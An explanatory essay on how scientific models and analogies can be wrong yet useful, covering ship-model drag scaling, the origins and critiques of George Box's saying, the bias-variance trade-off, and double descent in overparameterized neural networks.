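# Models and analogies in science: how they can be wrong and still useful

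## Models, analogies and the ways they can be wrong

A scientific model is an object, a description or a set of equations that people study in place of some part of the world, called its target, to learn about that target. An analogy is a comparison that identifies ways in which two things are alike. Scientists use analogies to apply what they know about something familiar to something less familiar.

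Models usually misdescribe their targets, often by design, and analogies hold only in part. Scientists know this and still use both with considerable success. The statistician George Box's well-known saying is that all models are wrong, but some are useful. Statisticians, physicists and philosophers have long studied why reasoning from something false so often gives the right prediction or explanation, and whether anyone can tell in advance when it will. The question also bears on the common practice of understanding artificial intelligence by comparing it with people.

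### Models and their targets

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, introduce models with a shipbuilder's problem. A company finds its ocean liner too slow and needs to know how powerful a new engine must be. The builder could install an engine based on a guess, but it is cheaper to pull a small copy of the hull through a long tank of water and measure the resistance. The small hull is the model and the liner at sea is the target. The builder studies the model only to learn about the liner, and so must then translate facts about the model into claims about the liner. Suppose the scale is 1:100, so that a 200-metre liner becomes a two-metre hull.

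This hull is a scale model, an enlarged or reduced copy of its target. A statistical model is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the modeller sets to fit a body of data as closely as possible. A toy model, such as the economist Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, is extremely simplified and includes only a few of the causes at work. A model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that biologists study as a stand-in for another species, often our own.

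Many models exist only on paper or in someone's head. Nguyen and Frigg's second example is a stunt planner who has to get a car across London's Tower Bridge while the bridge is half open. The planner imagines a perfect sphere rolling up one slope and flying across a gap to another, in a vacuum, with the Earth's gravity as the only force. Newton's laws then give the lowest speed at which the sphere clears the gap. The planner has deliberately ignored the car's real shape and the air around it. A wrong measurement of the bridge's angle, however, would be an unintended error. If the real slopes are twice as steep as those in the model, the calculated speed is too low and the car falls into the Thames.

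Even then, the model is still a model of that jump. Nguyen and Frigg separate the question of what makes something a model of a given target from the question of what makes it an accurate one. A builder who has no plans of the ship might start with an empty barrel as the model hull. The barrel is a bad model of the ship, but it has to be a model of the ship to be a bad one. Accuracy also comes in degrees, depending on how many features of the target a model covers and how well it covers each. A model can therefore be right about some things and badly wrong about others.

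### Why nobody multiplies the model ship's resistance by 100

The model ship copies the shape of the hull but not its material; builders have used wood, steel and paraffin wax. The difference in material does little harm in the tank as long as the surface is not too rough. Working out the ship's resistance from the model's is harder, even though the model copies the hull's shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that a ship need not meet one hundred times the resistance of its 1:100 model, and that the true relation between the two is complicated.

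This is because water exerts two main kinds of resistance on a hull, which grow at different rates as the hull gets larger. Moving the hull takes force both to raise waves and to overcome the friction of water along its surface.

The waves a ship makes depend on the balance between the water's motion and gravity. The Froude number, V/√(gL), measures this balance, where V is the ship's speed, L its length and g the strength of gravity. Two hulls with the same shape and Froude number make the same wave pattern, scaled to their size. A model a hundredth as long as the ship must therefore move at a tenth of the ship's speed, because the square root of 100 is 10. Drag of a given kind grows with the hull's wetted area times the square of its speed. The ship has 10,000 times the model's area and 100 times its squared speed, so its wave drag is a million times the model's.

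Friction depends on a different quantity, the Reynolds number, VL/ν, where ν is the water's viscosity (roughly, its stickiness). At a tenth of the speed and a hundredth of the length, the model's Reynolds number is a thousandth of the ship's. To make the two equal, the builder would need a liquid a thousand times less viscous than water, and *Modeling and Similarity* (Wassgren, 2016) notes that no common liquid comes close. So the builder has to use water, which is in effect too sticky for a model that small.

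*Resistance tests*, a procedure of the International Towing Tank Conference, gives a standard formula for the friction coefficient, which is the friction drag after dividing out area, speed and the density of water. The formula is 0.075/(log₁₀Re − 2)², where Re is the Reynolds number. For a 200-metre ship at 10 metres per second, Re is about two billion and the coefficient is about 0.0014. For the two-metre model at one metre per second, Re is about two million and the coefficient is about 0.0041, nearly three times as large. So the ship's friction is only about 350,000 times the model's, while its wave drag is a million times the model's.

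Suppose the gauge in the tank reads 3 newtons, 2 from friction and 1 from waves. Multiplying the total by 100 gives 300 newtons, only about enough to lift a heavy suitcase. Multiplying it by a million gives 3 million newtons, which is far too much. Scaling the two parts separately gives 1 million newtons for the waves and about 0.7 million for friction, or about 1.7 million in all.

In the procedure Wassgren describes, engineers tow the model at the speed that gives it the same Froude number as the ship, measure the total drag, then calculate the model's friction and subtract it. They treat the rest as wave drag, scale it up, and add the calculated friction of the full-sized ship. For a 1:80 model of the US Navy frigate *Oliver Hazard Perry*, the resulting estimate was within about 5% of the drag measured on the real ship.

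One success does not make the method sound in general. The subtraction assumes that friction and waves do not affect each other, and naval architects have known almost since they began using it that this is a weakness. *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics* (Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik, 2022) collects the evidence that friction and waves do interact. A hull drags a layer of slowed water along with it. This layer affects the waves, and its thickness does not shrink in proportion to the hull. A theory that leaves out viscosity predicts the same wave drag whether a ship goes forwards or backwards, which is not true of real ships. Terziev and colleagues also warn that engineers can reach thousands of different power estimates for a single vessel, depending on how they calculate each component. They nevertheless concluded in 2022 that computer simulation of full-sized ships was not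 ready to replace the tank, because there was too little computing power and too little full-scale data to check the simulations against.

### Analogies, and how they differ from models

An analogy has a source, the more familiar system, and a target, the less familiar one we want to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy: the source and the target are alike in certain known ways; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way about life on other planets, with the Earth as the source and the other planets as the target. Like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that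 they too have inhabitants.

Reid's conclusion does not follow from the premises with certainty, and Reid did not claim it did. The argument gives a reason to take an idea seriously before anyone can test it. The philosopher of science Daniela Bailer-Jones used this point to distinguish analogical arguments from models. Analogical arguments are meant to make a claim plausible, and critics judge an analogy by how alike its source and target are. Models are tools for prediction and explanation. A model succeeds if it gives access to a phenomenon, which for Bailer-Jones means making sense of the data scientists have about it.

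A model needs to be like its target only in the respects that its particular job depends on. A museum replica of the liner, with a steel hull, painted funnels and tiny lifeboats, is much more like the ship than a bare lump of paraffin wax is. But the wax is the better model for choosing an engine, provided that its underwater shape is right, because the drag measured on it in the towing tank can be corrected and used to calculate the drag on the ship.

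Many models nevertheless begin as analogies. In the 1840s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the existing mathematics of heat conduction to describe the attraction between electric charges. *Modelling data* (Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones, 2002) presents this as a case in which the analogy supplied the equations. The initial reason for trying those equations on electricity was a likeness between the two phenomena. Once Thomson had a model of electrostatics, its merit depended on how well it accounted for electrical phenomena, and it no longer mattered how much electricity resembles heat in other ways.

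The line between models and analogies is less sharp in some other cases. Economists have built a hydraulic model of an economy, in which flowing water stands for flowing money, and the machine is both a model and the source of an analogy. Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones write that "any analogy carries disanalogies with it", and they see no harm in this as long as users know how far the analogy applies. Philosophers call the known likenesses the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the unchecked features the neutral analogy.

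### Four ways of being wrong

When somebody calls a model wrong, the complaint can be any of at least four, and they differ in how much damage they do.

The mildest way a model can be wrong is by leaving something out. The hull in the tank has no engine, cabins or cargo. Some philosophers hold that such an omission is not a falsehood. A table of the planets' future positions, for example, can be true in every line even though it omits what the planets are made of. Others reply that an omission can amount to a false claim when the missing factor is one of the causes of the modelled behaviour. Both sides have a point. Leaving out the cabins doesn't affect the hull's drag in calm water, but wind and swell greatly affect drag in the open sea, so a builder who quotes the calm-water figure for an Atlantic winter is making a false claim.

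A modeller can also include something false on purpose. In 1898 J. H. Michell published a formula for the wave drag of a ship that treats the water as having no viscosity and the hull as thin. Neither assumption is true of any ship. They made the problem tractable, but they also make the calculated drag swing up and down more than the measured drag as the speed changes. Later researchers who put some viscosity back into the theory got a smoother curve, closer to the experiments. A deliberate simplification or distortion like Michell's is usually called an idealization. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* contrasts idealizations with artifacts, which are features of a model that nobody intended to represent anything, such as the colours of the wooden balls in a classroom model of a molecule. The excess friction on the model ship is also an artifact, an unwanted result of using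 ordinary water.

Numerical inexactness is a separate fault. A predicted drag that is 5% too high describes the real ship slightly inaccurately. The philosopher John Norton reserves the word "approximation" for inexact descriptions of the target itself, and says that an idealization introduces a second system, real or imaginary, to stand for the target. Saying that a real pendulum takes roughly two seconds to swing is an approximation, but calculating as if its string had no mass is an idealization, because the calculation is about a different, imaginary pendulum. Michell's formula is likewise about an imaginary ship in an imaginary sea, and how close its results come to a real ship's drag is a separate question.

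The last complaint is that the model contains something that does not exist. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance filling all of space, the ether, and tried to work out what sort of mechanism it could be. Thomson, developing a model by James Clerk Maxwell, pictured rigid boxes, each with a rapidly spinning gyroscope inside. Suárez describes this construction in *The Ample Modelling Mind* while recounting the French physicist Pierre Duhem's scorn for it. There is no ether, so no change to the size of the boxes or the spin of the gyroscopes could have brought the model closer to its supposed target.

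A model can lack a target without anyone having made a mistake. Shipyards sometimes test a model of a new design and then never build the ship. Nobody involved believed that the ship existed, and the measured drag is still good evidence about how such a ship would have behaved.

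## What George Box meant by "all models are wrong"

George Box did write "all models are wrong, but some are useful", though not in "Science and Statistics", the 1976 paper usually cited for it. Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced the wording in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). In the 1976 paper, Box uses the words "all models are wrong" twice, each time to introduce advice. He first writes that, since all models are wrong, scientists cannot reach a correct one by "excessive elaboration" and should look for an economical description instead. In the next paragraph, he writes that, for the same reason, they must be alert to "what is importantly wrong". The words "some are useful" do not appear, but Box expresses a similar idea when he remarks that statisticians make assumptions they know are false but believe may be useful.

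The complete sentence dates from a conference that the US Army Research Office held in North Carolina in April 1978. In the printed version of his talk, *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), Box used it as a section heading and did not repeat it in the text underneath.

The best-known version of the saying is on page 424 of a 1987 textbook by Box and Norman Draper, in a passage about fitting polynomials. A chemist may want to know how the yield of a process depends on temperature, T, without knowing the true curve. A formula such as a + bT + cT² can fit the curve well over a limited range, even though it doesn't describe the underlying chemistry. Box and Draper say that this need not make the polynomial less useful, because all models are approximations, and continue, "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful." People who quote the line usually drop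 the first word. A gloomier version, about how wrong models must be before they stop being useful, also circulates online and comes from page 74 of the same book.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Historians of the saying often list the mathematician John von Neumann as a forerunner, but the evidence is thin. In *The Mathematician*, an essay on how mathematicians work, von Neumann (1947) remarked that truth is "much too complicated to allow anything but approximations". The remark is an aside in a sentence about whether mathematical ideas originate in experience, and he was not discussing scientific models.

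The Danish statistician Georg Rasch has a much better claim. In a 1960 book on intelligence tests, he wrote that no model is true, not even Newton's laws, and that what matters is whether a model is applicable to a given purpose. In *All Statistical Models are Wrong!*, his remarks at a conference in 1973, three years before Box's paper, he said that "every model is basically wrong", by which he meant that any model will fail a statistical test if there are enough data.

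One case he discussed was an experiment from the 1890s, in which the biologist Raphael Weldon recorded 26,306 rolls of 12 dice, or 315,672 results. A fair die shows a five or a six one time in three, or 33.33% of the time. Weldon's dice did so 33.77% of the time. In 600 results, chance alone typically moves that percentage by about two points, so nobody would notice such a small bias. In 315,672 results, chance typically moves it by less than a tenth of a point, so the bias is unmistakable. Whether the model of a fair die passes the test therefore depends on the amount of data, even though the dice are equally unfair in both cases.

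Rasch concluded that a model that fails a test can still be used if the failure doesn't matter for the purpose. He did not think a discrepancy was unimportant just because it was small, though. By the measure under discussion at the conference, the fair-die model lost only 0.000024 of the information in Weldon's data. But Rasch asked what we should think if repeated experiments kept finding the deviation in the same place, which would matter to a casino.

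### Sponsor first, then critic

If every model is wrong, a modeller needs some way of deciding which faults to fix. Box recommended a cycle.

The modeller first plots the data, considers what is already known about the subject, and picks a simple model worth trying. The modeller then analyses the data as if the model were true, estimating its parameters and drawing conclusions that depend on the model being applicable. Next, the modeller changes attitude, in Box's words, "from that of sponsor to that of critic", and examines the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the fitted model's values. If the residuals show no pattern, the modeller keeps the model for now. If they do show one, it often suggests what to change, and the modeller repeats the process with a new model.

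Rasch's example of a pendulum shows several turns of this cycle. The textbook pendulum is a heavy point on a weightless string, swinging without friction in a vacuum. Suppose someone releases a real pendulum at 10 degrees. The model implies that every swing will reach 10 degrees, but the measured swings reach 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, leaving residuals of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Random measurement errors would fall on both sides of zero, but these residuals move steadily in one direction, so the pendulum must be losing energy. The modeller adds a term for friction. According to Rasch, the new model works for days before another systematic deviation appears. The modeller could then correct for air resistance, but the geophysicists who used such pendulums did not need to, because the model with friction was good enough to measure the strength of gravity to the seven decimal places they wanted.

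Box compared examining residuals to a chemist checking whether the liquid left over from an extraction still contains anything of value. Once the residuals contain no more information, everything extractable is in the model. But he added in a footnote that residuals that look like pure noise may still depend on an input nobody has thought to measure. The cycle is therefore only a pursuit of the perfect model, just as the Declaration of Independence promises only the pursuit of happiness.

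The cycle can also fail when fitting hides the fault. Suppose that five readings should be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but someone types the last one as 15. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a straight line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here that line is y = 3x − 4, where x is the reading's position in the list. The mistyped reading is 10 too high but only 4 above the line, because it has pulled the line towards itself. The fourth reading, which is correct, is 4 below the line. Someone looking only at the size of the residuals would have equal reason to suspect both readings.

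Other faults barely show in the residuals. Bartlett's test, a standard way of checking whether several groups of measurements are equally spread out, assumes that the measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If extreme values are slightly more common than in that distribution, the test can give badly wrong answers, and the excess is often too small for the usual checks to detect. Box advised protecting the analysis against such faults from the start with what he called a robust procedure, one whose answers change little when its assumptions fail in ways that are common in practice. He preferred to do this by adding to the model, "judiciously and grudgingly", whatever was needed to guard against the likely faults.

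Box treated the harm done by a false assumption as roughly how far the assumption is from the truth multiplied by how fast the answer changes as the assumption moves away from the truth. This gives the phrase "importantly wrong" a more exact meaning. In the towing tank, a model hull of completely the wrong colour gives the right drag, because drag does not depend on colour. Towing the same hull just 5% too fast raises the drag by 10% or more. Likewise, a departure from the normal distribution that ruins Bartlett's test has little effect on the usual tests that compare averages. Box made the same point in the 1976 paper when he wrote that it is inappropriate to worry about mice when there are tigers abroad.

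### The argument, premise by premise

Under the famous heading, Box argues that it would be very remarkable if a simple model represented any real system exactly. Adding detail does not solve the problem, because there is always more to add. He concludes that we should ask whether a model is "illuminating and useful" rather than whether it is true.

The premise about simple models is plausible, and Weldon's dice are good evidence for it, since a real die is very unlikely to be exactly fair. But the premise does not cover every modeling assumption. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) distinguishes models that their users believe could not possibly be accurate from models that might be. The stunt planner's spherical car could not be accurate, but a doctor who assumes that a certain virus causes a certain disease may be right, even though that assumption is also a simplification.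 Box wrote "all" in his heading, but nobody knows that every assumption like the doctor's is wrong.

Box's premise also covers only simple models. The conclusion extends to complicated ones because there is always more detail to add, as Box illustrates in another footnote. A modeller assumes that errors follow the normal distribution. A critic objects that extreme errors may be more common than that, so the modeller adds a parameter to allow for them. The critic then suggests that the errors may be lopsided, or that each error may be related to the one before it, or to the one before that. After running out of objections about the errors, the critic can still question the shape of the main equation and the choice of inputs.

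So nobody can guard against every possible fault in advance. But a possible fault may not be real, and the next addition may still help, as the friction term did for the pendulum. Computers have also made additions much easier to handle since the 1970s. In *Wonderful Examples, but Let's not Close Our Eyes* (2014), the statistician David Hand notes that Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty about a model's parameters as probabilities, now handle very elaborate models with relative ease, but warns that such models can be misspecified in many ways. Advances in computing have therefore weakened Box's practical objection to detail without ending the process. Box also had other reasons for wanting few parameters, a quality he called parsimony, including the greater precision it usually brings.

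The proposal to ask about usefulness instead of truth is the hardest part to assess, because Box never says exactly what "useful" means. According to *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023), statisticians often quote the saying, but few if any have examined in depth how to define a model's usefulness. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* defines a model as useful if people who base decisions on it can expect results that are acceptably good compared with the best they could have achieved. By this standard, a 5% error in a ship's predicted drag does not matter if the builder would have ordered the same engine anyway. Hand adds that a useful model should be comprehensible to the scientists who asked for it. That is closer to Box's other word, "illuminating", but a model can be useful without being illuminating, as when a forecasting formula works well for years without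 showing why it works.

Box gave up the demand that a model be true in every respect, but modellers still have to care about truth. A critic who examines residuals is checking whether the model agrees with the world. Box dismissed the question "Is the model true?" only if truth means "the whole truth", and he praised the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly, partly because it comes from a physical picture of how molecules behave.

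### Objections to the word "wrong"

The British statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that it is unhelpful to say that all models are wrong. Models are meant to simplify, he argued, and nobody supposed that a few formulas could describe a complicated system exactly. Box would have agreed with most of this, but he was addressing people who knew it and still forgot it in practice. The standard statistical model of his day applied to every observation, which implies that experimenters never make mistakes. Box found it remarkable that anyone took such a model seriously.

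J. Michael Steele, another statistician, compared models with city maps. A map is wrong if it misnames a building or shows a one-way street pointing the wrong way, but not if it leaves out the trees, which it isn't meant to show. In a 2008 reply, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, accepted Steele's point but defended the saying as a reminder that every model has imperfections, including those that seem to be working.

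Steele is right about omissions, but the typical statistical model also contains false assumptions. Box wrote in 1976 that "in nature there never was a normal distribution, there never was a straight line", so a model that contains either one assumes something false about the world. Even a city map does this on a small scale. It shows part of a round planet as flat, which puts distances out by about a millimetre over ten kilometres. The map is wrong but not importantly wrong, because an error that small doesn't affect anyone's ability to find their way.

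Engineers sometimes object that a validated model is right within its domain. A model is validated by comparing its results with measurements, over a stated range of conditions and to a stated accuracy. If a method predicts the drag of frigates to within 5%, these engineers see no reason to call it wrong. The dispute is mostly about whether "wrong" applies to the model's assumptions or to the claim made about its accuracy. The claim "this method is accurate to 5% for hulls like these" can be true even though the method treats friction and waves as independent, which they are not. The engineers' usage forces people to state the range and the accuracy, but it is less helpful at the edges of the range. A false assumption that caused no problems in the tests may cause large errors on a new kind of hull, and an engineer who remembers that the assumption is false is more likely to anticipate this.

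Some critics have reversed the saying. In a talk called *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*, the statistician Thaddeus Tarpey treated a model as a means of extracting information from data and argued that a model can be correct without being the true one. For instance, a line that gives the average weight of adults at each height can be correct about the averages, although height is only one of many things that affect weight. This is a fair point about models used to make limited claims, but it does not defend the many models whose users also assume that the scatter around the line is normal and equally wide everywhere.

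*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) goes further and proposes that "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful." The argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can only interpret what people say if we take most of their beliefs to be true. We could not understand someone who was wrong about everything. The paper treats a model as a set of beliefs already corrected by colleagues and data, and keeps Box's warning against endless elaboration. But Davidson's argument is about what people actually believe, and modellers do not believe many of their own assumptions. The stunt planner does not think that the car is a sphere, and Box's sponsor analyses the data "as if we believed it".

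### Whether the saying is trivial

If "wrong" means only "incomplete", the saying is true of every description. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* (2013) comes close to this reading when it says that all models are wrong "under the highest epistemic standards" because no model is exactly like its target in every respect. Since every model fails that standard, it doesn't help in choosing between two models.

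Box's text supports this weak reading in places, as when he takes truth to mean the whole truth. Elsewhere he means something stronger. He says that modellers know their assumptions to be false, and most of his examples are false statements, such as that errors are independent or that observations contain no mistakes. On that reading the saying is informative, but it may have exceptions, such as the doctor's virus. Rasch's version, that every model fails given enough data, is also informative, and people can test it by collecting more data.

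The stronger readings still give a modeller no way to judge how wrong a given model is, and there may be no single answer. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* points out that we can measure how well a model matches a set of data but never its exact distance from reality, and that different measures can rank the same models differently. The saying is a handy excuse for a bad model partly because it applies equally to a good one.

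Box's advice to look for what is importantly wrong is less obvious than the saying, and he thought his fellow statisticians had trouble following it. They had spent years developing tests that do not assume a normal distribution. But in Box's simulations, departures from normality hardly affected the ordinary test, which does assume one, while correlation between successive measurements distorted the results of both kinds of test.

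## Why a simple false model can predict better than a complicated one

Box wanted models to have few parameters, partly because each one makes a model's predictions less precise. This loss of precision can be so large that a model with the wrong form predicts better than a model with the right one.

Take the chemist who wants to predict a yield from the temperature. At a given temperature the true average yield is f. A new measurement y differs from f by a random error e, which averages zero and has variance σ² (the average of its square). The chemist fits a model to n earlier measurements and gets a prediction ŷ. If the chemist repeated those n measurements, the random errors would come out differently, and so would ŷ. Let m be the average of ŷ over many such repetitions. The error in one prediction then splits into three parts:

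y − ŷ = e + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average zero, because e and m − ŷ both average zero and the error in the new measurement is unrelated to the errors in the old ones. That leaves

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (m − ŷ)² + σ²

The first term, the squared bias, is the error that would remain if the chemist averaged the predictions from endless repetitions. It comes from giving the model the wrong form. The second term, the variance, measures how much the predictions change from one data set to another. The last term is noise, which no model can remove.

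### What each parameter costs

In an appendix to the 1979 paper, Box gave a formula for the variance of the fitted values. If a model has p parameters and the chemist fits it to n measurements by least squares, this variance averages pσ²/n. The formula is exact for polynomials and other models that are linear in their parameters, provided that the errors are independent and all have variance σ².

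The extreme cases show where the formula comes from. If a model has one parameter, a constant yield, its fitted value is the average of all n measurements, which has variance σ²/n. A model with as many parameters as measurements can pass through every point, so its fitted values are just the measurements, with all their noise, and have variance σ². Between these extremes, each extra parameter adds another σ²/n.

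Now suppose that σ² is 1 and that the yield really follows a curve with six parameters. One chemist fits a curve of exactly the right form, which has no bias. Another fits a straight line, which has two parameters and the wrong form, with a squared bias that averages 0.05 over the temperatures of interest. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the expected squared errors are:

| Measurements | False straight line | Correct six-parameter curve |
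|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 + 2/20 = 0.15 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.05 + 2/80 = 0.075 | 6/80 = 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.05 + 2/400 = 0.055 | 6/400 = 0.015 |

With 20 measurements, the false line has half the error of the correct curve. Their errors are equal at 80 measurements, and beyond that the curve's error is smaller by a growing margin, because more data reduce variance but not bias. This break-even point equals the number of extra parameters times σ², divided by the squared bias, here 4 × 1/0.05 = 80. It would be higher if the measurements were noisier and lower if the line were more biased.

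The chemist can't look up the bias, and testing the line against the data often won't reveal it. With 80 measurements, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the curvature about two times in three. Rasch was right that any false model will fail a test given enough data, but the line can stop being the better predictor before it is likely to fail one.

A modeller who knows something about the target can sometimes use fewer parameters without adding much bias. Box's example is a stirred tank, whose output depends on what has recently flowed into it. A modeller who knows nothing about mixing might give each input its own weight, which takes 21 parameters if the current input and the previous 20 all matter. Knowing that an input's influence fades by a constant fraction at each step reduces this to two parameters, one for the overall strength and one for the rate of fading. With the same data,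 the two-parameter model's average variance is less than a tenth as large.

### Which false assumptions do the damage

The formula pσ²/n itself depends on an assumption that is often false, namely that the errors are independent. Box's rule for judging how much such a fault matters, the size of the departure times the sensitivity of the answer to it, comes from the study of measuring instruments. If a result g depends on some quantity β, and the modeller uses the value β₀ when the true value is β, the error transmitted to the result is approximately

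(β − β₀) × dg/dβ

Suppose someone averages ten successive measurements, each with error variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/10. If only neighbouring errors are correlated, with correlation ρ, the variance is (σ²/10)(1 + 1.8ρ). A correlation of 0.4 makes the variance 72% larger than the value for independent errors, because neighbouring errors tend to go in the same direction and cancel less. A correlation of −0.4 makes it 72% smaller.

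The shape of the errors' distribution often matters much less. Box reanalysed Charles Darwin's measurements of the difference in height between the two plants in each of 15 pairs. Replacing the normal distribution with a flat, rectangular one is a drastic change, but it moved the significance level of the standard test only from 2.485% to 2.388%.

In the simulation behind Box's complaint about his fellow statisticians, a computer drew two samples of ten values with the same true mean, and a t-test, the usual method of comparing two averages, checked whether the means differed. At the 5% level, the test should raise a false alarm in about 50 of every 1,000 trials, give or take 7 or so by chance. Box ran 1,000 trials for each combination of distribution and correlation, then did the same with the values randomly divided between the two samples. These are the numbers of false alarms:

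| Correlation between neighbours | Rectangular | Normal | Skewed | After randomization (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 54 | 47 | 60, 43, 49 |
| +0.4 | 125 | 105 | 114 | 59, 58, 54 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 48, 55, 63 |

When the errors were independent, the rectangular and skewed distributions gave 56 and 47 false alarms, about as many as a normal distribution would. A correlation of +0.4 between errors more than doubled the expected number. A correlation of −0.4 nearly eliminated false alarms, but a test that almost never raises one will also miss many real differences.

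The Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves and does not assume a normal distribution. It did little better under positive correlation, with 96 to 110 false alarms. Randomization restored the proper rate. In a laboratory, this means drawing lots to decide which batches get which treatment, instead of giving one treatment to the first ten batches and the other to the next ten. A slow drift in the equipment then affects both groups about equally. Box did not think the false alarm rate was a test's most important property, but the designers of tests like Mann–Whitney did care about it.

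Economists cannot randomize the order of historical events, so they have to deal with correlation in other ways. In 1969 Coen, Gomme and Kendall published a regression, an equation fitted to data, based on 55 quarterly values of the *Financial Times* share index. Besides a time trend, their equation included British car production six quarters earlier and an index of commodity prices seven quarters earlier. Both effects appeared highly significant, and the three concluded that car production and commodity prices could be used to predict share prices more than a year ahead.

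The least-squares analysis treated the errors in successive quarters as independent. But if share prices are higher than the equation implies in one quarter, they are usually still higher in the next, so 55 quarters hold far less information than 55 independent observations would. When Box and Paul Newbold reanalysed the data in 1971, allowing for this correlation, the apparent effects vanished. The original analysis had inflated the measures of significance about tenfold. They also found that using today's share price as the forecast of future prices worked much better than the regression. That rule is also false, because share prices change, but it has no coefficients to estimate.

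An analysis can succeed even if it wrongly assumes independence. *The Two Cultures* (Kass, 2021) gives an example. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote each of 12 disputed essays in *The Federalist*, a collection that argued for ratifying the US Constitution. They estimated how often each man used 165 selected words, and assumed that the rates for different words were independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any writer. They then investigated how correlation between words would affect their results, whether a few words had too much influence, and whether simpler methods agreed. The evidence favoured Madison for all 12 essays, decisively for ten. The share-price study did not include a similar check of how much error its independence assumption could cause.

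### More parameters than data

Kass remembers a colleague, the computer scientist Roni Rosenfeld, joking that statisticians attack problems with 10 parameters and try to get it right, while computer scientists use 10 million and try to get an answer. The success of modern neural networks makes the joke seem unfair to computer scientists. A neural network is a formula built from layers of simple units, with adjustable weights as its parameters. Many networks have more weights than data points to fit, and can fit those points perfectly, including the noise. Their predictions are often excellent, even though the reasoning behind pσ²/n implies that they should be terrible.

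When researchers fit ever larger models to the same data, the error on new cases falls at first because bias falls. The error then rises because variance increases by more than bias falls, and it peaks at around the size where a model can just fit every data point. Up to this point, the results agree with Box. But as the models grow further, the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Machine-learning researchers call this double descent. The name dates from 2019, though physicists had described the effect by 1989.

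A small example shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose a model predicts a quantity as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the modeller has only one case to fit, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 10. Any two weights that add up to 10 fit this case perfectly, including 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 1,000 and −990. In the next case the answer is again 10, but each input has an independent error of about 0.1. The prediction will typically be wrong by 0.7 with weights of 5 and 5, by 1 with 10 and 0, and by 141 with 1,000 and −990. All three solutions have two parameters and fit the first case equally well, so the prediction error depends on which one the fitting method produces. For linear models, this is usually the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is 5 and 5.

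When a model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly, only one set of parameter values works, and it often includes huge positive and negative values that cancel out on the old data but not on new data. With many more parameters, infinitely many sets of values fit perfectly, and the fitting method can find one without such extreme values.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds a general explanation on this idea. A modeller can avoid complicated solutions without forbidding them by using what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that still allows complicated ones when simple ones don't fit the data. ("Bias" here doesn't mean the error in the trade-off.) Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect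 fit with the smallest penalty is that line, and all the higher coefficients stay at zero.

Wilson tested this on three problems with different amounts of data, fitting a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with the penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size. The chemist could therefore also use six parameters with a well-chosen penalty, which could come close to the line when data are scarce and to the correct curve when they are plentiful. Wilson therefore considers "trade-off" a misleading name for the relation between bias and variance.

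The number of parameters is then a poor measure of complexity. One alternative is the effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where each λᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens when the parameters change in one direction, and α is a fixed constant. If α is 1, a direction with λ = 99 counts as 0.99 of a parameter, and one with λ = 0.01 counts as about 0.01. Wilson calculated this for an image-recognition network and for a simple linear model. As the number of parameters grew, the effective dimensionality of both models rose until they could fit their data perfectly. After that it fell, and so did the error on new cases.

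There is also a mathematical guarantee that makes no reference to the number of parameters. Suppose that someone can compress a trained model into K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases of the same kind exceeds its error rate on the n training cases by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For 50,000 training cases, a compressed size of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 8 percentage points, whether the model has ten parameters or ten million. At 100,000 bits, the limit is 83 points, which is nearly useless. Wilson reports that researchers have used results of this kind to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of the images in a standard collection.

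Box's preference for simplicity therefore holds up better than his way of measuring simplicity. The formula pσ²/n is correct for ordinary least squares, the case he was discussing, but does not apply to a method that favours some solutions over others.

Huge models do not always predict well, though. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that linear regression has been proven to predict well after fitting noisy data perfectly, but only under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary together. Double descent may also matter less in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the effect generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices, such as stopping early, prevent it. Many large language models also have fewer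 parameters than data points. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks lean more strongly towards simple solutions.

### Forecasting hurricanes without the equations

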